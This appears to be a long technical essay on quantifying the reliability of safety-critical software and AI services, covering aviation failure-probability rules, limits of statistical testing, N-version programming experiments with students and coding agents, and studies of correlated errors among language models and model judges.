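A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. For a catastrophe that needs only two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA limits each failure separately. The chance that the hidden failure is present should not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the other failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a pair of failures has a combined probability of one in a billion but still breaks the rule, because maintenance checks for the hidden failure only every 1,000 hours and the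 chance that it is present reaches 4 in 1,000. A similar rule would suit an AI service whose checker might silently stop working. Without it, a very reliable main model could keep the joint failure rate within the limit while the checker did nothing.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) quotes a US military airworthiness handbook that limits the probability of common-mode failure in certain flight systems to one in a billion, unless the buyer specifies another figure. Applicants verify that they meet the limit with hazard analysis and fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that could cause a failure. Nobody counts actual failures, so whether a system is found to meet the limit depends on how well analysts have identified the shared causes.

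### Why software has no failure rate

In civil aviation, the fault trees used in the one-in-a-billion calculation leave out errors in conventional software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the industry's software guidelines avoid failure probabilities by design. The calculation covers hardware failures, but a software fault is one of the most likely reasons for identical computers to fail together.

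Software can have a meaningful failure probability even though a program in the same state always gives the same result for the same input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli pointed out that the inputs come from an unpredictable world. Failures therefore occur at random and at some average rate, but that rate is difficult to measure.

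Regulators instead ask for development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and code. The more harm a failure could do, the more rigorous the process must be. The FAA prefers this approach for complex systems because testers cannot try every state.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report no modern aircraft accidents caused by failure to verify that systems met their specifications. They trace the failures that have occurred to mistaken safety requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not deal with a fault in a single sensor. Engineers verify the software mostly through code review, automated analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but well understood. These methods work because engineers know how the software is supposed to produce its results. They don't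 know this about a large neural network, so a careful training process is weaker evidence than careful programming.

Even good processes miss some faults. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed at Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues note that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other sign of such a problem.

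In 2025 the aviation authorities of Europe, the United States, Canada and Brazil finished joint guidance on development errors that affect several supposedly independent components. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* calls for both a process that makes errors less likely and a design that can tolerate errors the process misses. Applicants look for every place where one error could cause a catastrophe, add protection where they can, and justify any exposure that remains. The protection has to match the error. For example, using different compilers to build the same source code for two computers protects against a faulty compiler but not against a mistake in the code.

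The guidance keeps this assessment qualitative. Analysts may add development errors to a fault tree, but without assigning them probabilities. Long service and extensive testing can help justify the remaining exposure, but they cannot replace a design that tolerates errors. The authorities also concluded that they could not fully harmonise what counts as acceptable without being too prescriptive. An AI regulator could use this method before anyone has measured a failure rate, but two assessors might still disagree about the same system. Such disagreements prompted the industry to ask for the guidance.

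### A failure rate for machine learning

Pai proposes giving machine-learning components the numerical targets that conventional software lacks. A neural network's failure probability is the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs. This is well defined even though a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same input. Pai expects regulators to require such targets. In 2025, the industry committees working on a standard had not yet published it.

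Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network examines 12 camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss no more than 1 sign in 5,000. If the network's misses are independent, it can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this limit. Pai sets a stricter limit of 10%, at which the system would miss about 1 sign in 20,000.

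The images are successive views of the same scene, though, so a network that misses the sign in one may miss it in the next for the same reason. Suppose glare hides 1 sign in 100 from the network in all 12 images, and the network misses 9.1% of the images of other signs. The network still meets the 10% requirement, but the system misses at least 1 sign in 100, fifty times the rate the assessment allows. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and says that testers must verify the system on realistic sequences. Assuming independence may be convenient for setting a target for each image, but only tests of whole approaches can show that the system meets its own target.

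The target is also lenient, because the safety assessment classes a missing alert as minor on the grounds that the pilot is still looking for the sign. The example therefore does not show how to verify a network whose failure would be catastrophic.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of cases. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

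$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, of no more than about 3 failures per 1,000 cases. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so ONR's strongest claim for a computer, 1 failure in 10,000 demands, needs about 46,000 such tests.

Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours. Even if all 8.7 million flights with the A330 software had passed without a failure, they would have supported a claim of only about one failure in 2.9 million flights.

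The rule works for joint failures too. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 cases, a tester would run both systems on about 300,000 cases and find none on which both failed, though either could fail alone. If one joint failure does occur, the tester needs about 474,000 cases to support the same limit. A pair whose true rate is exactly at the limit would nearly always fail this larger test.

Counting joint failures directly requires no assumption about independence. If a regulator let the developer assume independence, each system would have to fail on no more than about 1 case in 316, because multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000. Showing this would take only about 950 tests with no failures, so the assumption would replace more than 299,000 test cases.

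Test cases count in full only if they are independent and represent real use. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 questions and rewords each 100 ways. If rewording never changes whether the systems fail, the 300,000 cases contain only 3,000 independent ones, and a clean record supports a limit of 1 in 1,000.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait for one failure to about 114,000 years, and even with 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years.

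Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six measurements. They fitted a trend to the data and assumed that it would continue indefinitely. Programmers would still have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

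Testers also could not avoid the problem by multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, which assumes that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it were too weak to justify assuming it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that anyone who sets a numerical requirement for the most critical software also needs a rigorous demonstration that the system meets it, which developers do not usually supply. A Bayesian calculation shows how little a failure-free record can contribute to that demonstration. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ failure-free hours is $t/(t+s)$. After 1,000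 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments are much weaker against a limit on AI errors per case. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system handling one input a month could reach their target in 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight controls handle about ten inputs a second and testers cannot slow them down. But many AI services handle separate cases that a tester can run in parallel. If each case took three seconds, 250 copies of a service could process 300,000 cases in an hour.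 Judging the answers would take an expert 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

### Evidence beyond testing

Conservative Bayesian methods combine test results with prior evidence that a system can be trusted, such as a good development process or the record of similar products, while assuming as little as possible. The assessor states one belief, such as a 90% chance that a pair's joint failure rate is no worse than 1 in a million. The method then makes the assumptions least favourable to the claim, which are that the rate is exactly 1 in a million if the belief is right and just above the limit if it is wrong.

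Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence, $\epsilon$ the rate that the assessor believes in and $p$ the limit. After $n$ clean tests, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

| Prior confidence in 1 in a million | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 75% | 205,000 |
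| 90% | 83,000 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore remove most of the testing needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000, but it does not make the aviation target practical to test. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the failure rate was no worse than one in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it was no worse than one in a billion.

The prior also has to be justified. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that intensive, expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. A regulator should be especially wary of a developer whose claim of 90% confidence in a new language model rests on earlier models having done well on much smaller tests.

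Bloomfield and Rushby consider a proof that a program has no critical defects to be stronger evidence in principle than statistical testing, because it covers all conditions, as long as doubts about its assumptions have been resolved. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers have to design a system with proof in mind. A developer might prove that a small program always blocks drug doses above a fixed maximum. Proving that a language model recommends the right dose is much harder, because nobody has a complete formal definition of "right".

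A proved component can also back up an unproved one. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* extends an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that uses two different channels and doesn't require measuring the dependence between them. Suppose the main channel fails on 1 case in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a given case is then at most 1 in 10 million. A faultless backup never fails, so it doesn't matter which cases the main channel fails on. However, the 1 in 1,000 is a judgement about the proof and its assumptions, and if the specification is wrong, the backup can meet it and still do the wrong thing.

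### When the model or its inputs change

A clean test record applies only to the version tested. An update could introduce an error that both the model and its checker miss, and 300,000 clean cases on the old version cannot rule that out. Prior evidence can carry over in part. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. But the assessor needs separate evidence for the 90%, since retraining can change a model's behaviour on cases its developers did not mean to affect.

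Changed inputs can invalidate a test result even when the software stays the same. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units running identical software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's flight path produced a number too large for the software, both units shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. An AI service that passed its test without a joint failure can have the same problem. If a new kind of request made up 0.1% of its traffic and both systems failed together on 5% of those requests, that alone would cause 5 joint failures per 100,000 cases, five times the limit in the example. Neither the old tests nor a prior based on the old traffic would reveal these failures. Pai therefore ties a network's failure probability to a period over which its inputs should remain stable.

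Proof holds up best under both kinds of change. The program that blocks excessive doses will still block them after the developer replaces the language model, as long as the program and its connection to the model stay the same. It will also block them in response to unfamiliar requests that satisfy the proof's assumptions. But if doctors start using the service for children, the fixed maximum may be too high, and the program would then allow unsafe doses even though it works as proved.

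## Programs written several times over, in 1986 and 2026

Testers cannot run one program long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, seemed to offer a way round this. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs all run on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority answer. This applies design diversity to a whole program and guards against layered failure, because the vote goes wrong only if most of the programs fail on the same case.

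The technique was appealing because people assumed the programs would fail independently. If three programs each failed on 1 case in 1,000, any two of them would fail together on only 1 case in a million. There are three pairs, so the vote would go wrong on about 3 cases in a million. Some advocates concluded that voting could make up for using cheaper programs, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. Others wanted to save on testing by running two programs on the same cases and treating any answer both gave as correct.

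### The 1986 experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

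Most of the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average was 702 failures in a million cases, although the worst program had 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repetition, gives about 127 as the number expected if the failures had been independent. Chance could not plausibly explain a tenfold excess in so large a test, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

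Drawing programmers from two universities did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so it would have caught none of those errors as a backup. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Many of the shared failures came from the same mistakes in geometry. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these two possibilities. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and corrected. About half of the 45 faults they found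 involved more than one program.

They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily than mistakes that many people make. If so, more testing would improve each program but raise the beta factor.

The 1986 programmers were students, most with less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and Shape of Code notes that later experiments found much lower error rates. These are good reasons not to use the 1986 failure rates to predict those of professional software, but weaker reasons to dismiss the shared failures, because the group's most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others.

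Voting would still have helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts of how many programs failed on each case imply that at least two programs in the average trio would have failed together on about 37 cases in a million, while the average single program failed on 702 in a million. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average trio's record would therefore be poor evidence about the particular trio a company wanted to use.

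### How difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together just because some cases are harder than others, even if their programmers never communicate and share no bad habits. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software, which is harder to get right for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in perfect weather. If one program fails on an unknown case, that case is probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it.

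Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. Any program fails on 2% of the easy cases and 38% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Two teams write their programs completely separately, so on any given case, one program's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails.

1. On easy cases, both programs fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time.
2. On hard cases, both fail 0.38 × 0.38 = 14.44% of the time.
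3. Half the cases are of each kind, so both fail on 7.24% of all cases.

Multiplying the overall rates would have given a 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% chance that both programs fail. The programs fail independently on each case, but across all cases their failures have a correlation of 0.20. If the first program fails, there is a 95% chance that the case is hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 20% to 36.2%.

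Eckhardt and Lee's general result has the same form. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on case $x$. The average of $\theta$ over all cases is the failure rate of a typical program, and the average of $\theta^2$ is the joint failure rate of a typical pair:

$$q = \mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate that independence would predict. The second is the variance in difficulty from case to case, which is 0.0324 in the example, the extra 3.24%. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, so programs written in the same way will normally fail together more often than independence predicts.

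A failure correlation of 0.20 between two AI models therefore does not show that they share a supplier or training data, although shared training could increase it.

Difficulty also limits what a vote can achieve. A majority vote of three such programs is wrong on 16.2% of cases, compared with 10.4% if they failed independently. The gap can be much wider for very reliable programs. Eckhardt and Lee imagined programs that each fail on 2 cases in 10,000. About 99% of inputs never cause a failure, while the very hardest cause a tenth of the programs to fail. A vote of five would be roughly a hundred times as reliable as one program, but if failures were independent, it would be more than 100,000 times as reliable. Getting below one failure in a billion cases would take 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

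Adding programs makes the result worse on some cases. Suppose that 1% of cases each cause 60% of all programs to fail, and that no program fails on any other case. A single program fails on 0.6% of cases, a majority vote of three on 0.65% and a vote of five on 0.68%, because most programs are wrong on the difficult cases and a larger vote is more likely to match what most programs do. Eckhardt and Lee found that there can be a best number of programs, beyond which reliability falls. A low average failure rate doesn't rule this out, since it can hide a small group of cases that most programs get wrong.

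### Making the programs deliberately different

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all the programs as products of the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that have to work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the joint failure rate of one program from each becomes

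$$q = \mathrm{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathrm{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. In the following table, a program written by method A fails on 2% of one half of the cases and 38% of the other half, as before. Programs written by method B also fail on 20% of all cases, but they may fail on different ones.

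| Method B's difficulty | B fails on A's easy half | B fails on A's hard half | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 2% | 38% | 7.24% |
| Even | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Opposite to A's | 38% | 2% | 0.76% |

When inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, and vice versa, the pair fails together about a fifth as often as it would if failures were independent. A designer could therefore do better than independence. Even a partial difference in which inputs are hard helps, provided B is as reliable as A.

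There is little evidence that anyone can produce opposite difficulties on purpose. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive covariance from the 1986 programs. The covariance was negative in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that example rather contrived. The estimate also needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than an ordinary project would write. They conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between programs rather than assume it.

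Differences between methods that help a pair of programs can also make a majority vote of three less reliable. Suppose three separate groups of cases each make up 1% of the total. Method A always fails on the first and second groups, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third, and all three succeed on everything else. Each program therefore fails on 2% of cases. Three programs from method A would all fail on the same cases, so their vote would be wrong on 2%. A vote of one program from each method would be wrong on 3%, because two of the three programs fail on every group. Yet any two programs in the mixed trio fail together on only 1% of cases, half the rate for two programs from method A, so a cap on the joint failure rate of pairs would favour the mixed trio even though its vote is wrong more often.

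Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing valued that communication as a defence against mistakes in the requirements, which every program would share.

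### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing a program several times used to cost several times as much, so only a few safety-critical systems used the technique. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 missile specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, covering 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of these, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case test and went on to a million random cases. Most of the other 21 either never produced the required program or crashed immediately.

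| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per vote of three | about 37 | 131 |

On average, a vote of three of the agents' programs failed more often than a vote of three of the students' programs. This happened even though the agents' programs were better individually and looked much less correlated by the coincidence ratio, with 3.7 times the expected number of coincident failures instead of about ten times. In 1986, most of the coincident failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs, so a random trio seldom contained two that failed together. In 2026, many programs failed on exactly the same cases. Among the 210 pairs in which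 both programs failed at least once, 121 had identical failures, and a single group of 16 programs would account for nearly all of those 121.

The ratio is low largely because one program failed on 10,469 cases, more than the other 47 combined. Even independent failures would often have coincided with that program's. Without it, the expected number of coincident cases would fall from 115 to about 30, but the observed number would still be at least 419, because the programs in each of the three languages produced that many among themselves. Removing it would therefore raise the ratio from 3.7 to about 14 while barely changing the number of shared failures.

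Most of the failures came from one mistake, again in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which may not be the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a straight line, the circle through all three is far larger than the smallest one. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Switching to another agent or language often did not change which cases a program failed on.

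Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification allowed two ways of comparing angles that gave different answers in very close cases. The circle mistake looks more like the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, because the calculation itself is wrong.

Ron and colleagues then tried voting with every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups (68%) had no failures. The worst group failed on 419 cases, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

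The result is real, but voting explains less of it than these totals suggest. In 10,296 of the trios, at least two of the three programs came from the 27 perfect ones, so they could never be outvoted. The other 1,548 perfect trios had at most one perfect program, and voting masked the failures of the rest. The worst program contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average, so dropping it would have cut the average to 173 without any voting. A longer entrance test might have done as much. A program with the circle mistake failed on about 419 cases in a million, so it would nearly always pass 200 tests but would fail at least one of 10,000 about 98% of the time.

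However, a longer test needs known correct answers, which Ron and colleagues had only because they had a reference program. A vote works even when nobody knows the right answer. Their experiment also covered only one specification, which researchers have discussed for forty years. They tried each combination once, so a second run could give different counts.

### Twelve models on contest problems

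Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic checks and simulated votes among the rest.

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. To judge how much correlation had cost, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently:

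$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{reliability of one program}}{\text{reliability if independent} - \text{reliability of one program}}$$

A share of 1 would mean that voting helped as much as it would if the programs failed independently. The actual share was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so adding programs barely raised it. The choice of models made the most difference.

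| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The 0.43 does not by itself show that the models share flaws. In the example with easy and hard cases, a vote of three reduces failures from 20% to 16.2%, when independence would allow 10.4%. That is 0.39 of the reduction expected under independence, and difficulty alone explains the shortfall. Nogueira and colleagues calculated their independent baseline as if every test of a problem were equally hard, though they acknowledge that some are harder. They analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately when measuring shared failures, but that removes only part of the effect of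 difficulty. The gap between votes among programs from one model and votes among programs from several is better evidence of something beyond difficulty, because both kinds of vote faced the same problems. A company that asks one model for five programs gets less protection than five independent programs would give.

Mixing models did not beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS, the better of the two, scored 0.98 alone. For one pair of weak models, a vote of five programs was less reliable than a single program. The least correlated pair achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs, the highest share of any pair, but a pair that starts with lower reliability can gain a lot and still be less reliable than the best single model. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test their strongest model alone before paying for several.

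They also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same underlying fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. The task was to decide how values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size instead of the arrangement of the values. Details of each program determined which tests exposed the fault, so a different set of inputs might make such programs fail together much more often.

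Results on contest problems may not carry over to a company's actual work. Each problem has a precise specification and a single correct behaviour, so a computer can mark the answers and count the votes. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this is a best case for independence, since real software adds ambiguous requirements and tangled dependencies. That is plausible for shared misunderstandings, but they also left out 824 of the 1,651 problems in the original set as too hard and 342 as too easy. The range of difficulty in a company's work could be wider or narrower, which would change the benefit of voting.

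The tasks also do not show how voting would work for a letter to a customer or a treatment plan, where two good answers can differ and somebody has to decide whether they agree. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, and stronger ones may solve nearly all of these problems. If so, the few remaining failures would matter most, and the study cannot show how many of them different models would share.

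### Independence as a pass mark

A regulator might want to require that an AI model and its checker fail independently, because that would justify multiplying their failure rates, but the requirement could leave users with a less reliable system. With the programs from 2026, the average vote of three was wrong on 131 cases in a million, more than 400 times the roughly 0.3 expected if the programs had failed independently. The average single program was wrong on 387. The requirement would reject the vote and could leave users with a single program, which failed about three times as often.

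The result of such a test also depends on how many cases the tester runs. Suppose a model and its checker each fail on 1% of cases, with a failure correlation of 0.01. Both fail on about 1 case in 5,000, which is twice the rate expected under independence but one-fiftieth of the model's own failure rate. In a million cases, the tester would expect about 199 joint failures instead of 100, and would firmly reject independence. In 10,000 cases, the tester would expect about two instead of one. A conventional test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% would require at least four joint failures to reject independence, so the pair would pass about 86% of the time, and a developer could improve the chance of passing by running fewer cases.

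If two systems each failed on 20% of cases and their failures were independent, they could pass a test of any size, even though they would fail together about 200 times as often as the pair that the larger test rejected.

A limit on the joint failure rate avoids these problems. When three programs vote, the equivalent is the share of cases on which at least two fail. The developer would have to test the systems it meant to deploy, since trios from the same collection varied so much. Nogueira and colleagues' results are a reason to also measure how often the best component fails when used on its own. If the combination is no better, the extra systems add cost and complexity without making the service more reliable.

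Testers need correct answers from somewhere other than the systems they are testing. The old proposal treated agreement as proof of correctness, so two programs that made the same wrong decision would pass. A panel drawn from the agents that made the circle mistake could agree on every case and still be wrong on hundreds of them.

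## Measuring shared errors among language models

Public leaderboards record hundreds of language models' answers to the same questions. Because the questions come with an answer key, researchers can count shared mistakes without using one model to grade another. They have found that models from different companies share many errors. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is excessive, because that depends on how often they would expect unrelated models to fail on the same questions.

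### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and one run by the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

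On HELM, when both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Tempting wrong options could explain part of the gap. If 70% of wrong answers went to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two models choosing independently would still pick the same wrong option about 54% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an extreme case, in which models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least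 one model.

Kim and colleagues also found that on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the overlap between two models' errors, and coming from the same company added 6.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. On both leaderboards, the overlap was greatest when both models were accurate.

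Company names could be a poor guide to whether models share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Both models missed about 22% of all the questions. A customer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against these errors, despite using two suppliers.

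Greater overlap in the errors of more accurate models doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, or 10% of all questions. Two newer models are both wrong on only 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. Their overlap is higher, but they give the same wrong answer on only 3.2% of all questions.

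### A simulated hiring market

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and simulated employers who each interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had each chosen a quarter at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, because $0.75^{20}$ is about 0.003. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If every employer had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have received none.

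Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. The 20% may therefore include justified rejections, and a regulator would need to know how many qualified people were rejected by every employer.

A second simulation gave 30 employers one vacancy each, so the number of people hired could not depend on the models. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because the applicants it rated highest received many offers and could choose among them. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest models from several companies, which were more correlated than a random selection but also more accurate. A cap on correlation could have pushed employers towards less accurate models.

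A low average failure rate can also hide failures concentrated in a small group. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes a rare group of qualified people who are missing from the training data that several models share. All the models may reject everyone in the group and still be highly accurate overall. If the group made up 0.1% of applicants, rejecting all of them would add only 0.1 percentage points to the joint failure rate, so a regulator would have to measure the group's rate separately to detect this.

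### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. In its simplest form, it starts with $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of questions on which two models choose the same option. It compares this with $c_{\text{exp}}$, the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For questions with $m$ options and models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

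$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The product $a_1 a_2$ is the chance that both models are right, and the fraction is the chance that both choose the same wrong option if wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models would, positive when they agree more often, and negative when they agree less often.

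For example, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would choose the same option on about 65.3 questions on average. They actually agree on 75, 68 of them correctly and 7 incorrectly, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas an earlier measure, error consistency, counted them as agreement because it recorded only whether each answer was right. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model splits its confidence 51–49 between two options and the other splits it 49–51, their top answers differ although their predictions are almost identical. When CAPA uses these probabilities, $c_{\text{obs}}$ becomes the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models match.

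Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models that mark other models' work. Nine models judged written answers from 39 others without seeing the answer key. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The bias extended beyond models from the same company. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. They also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

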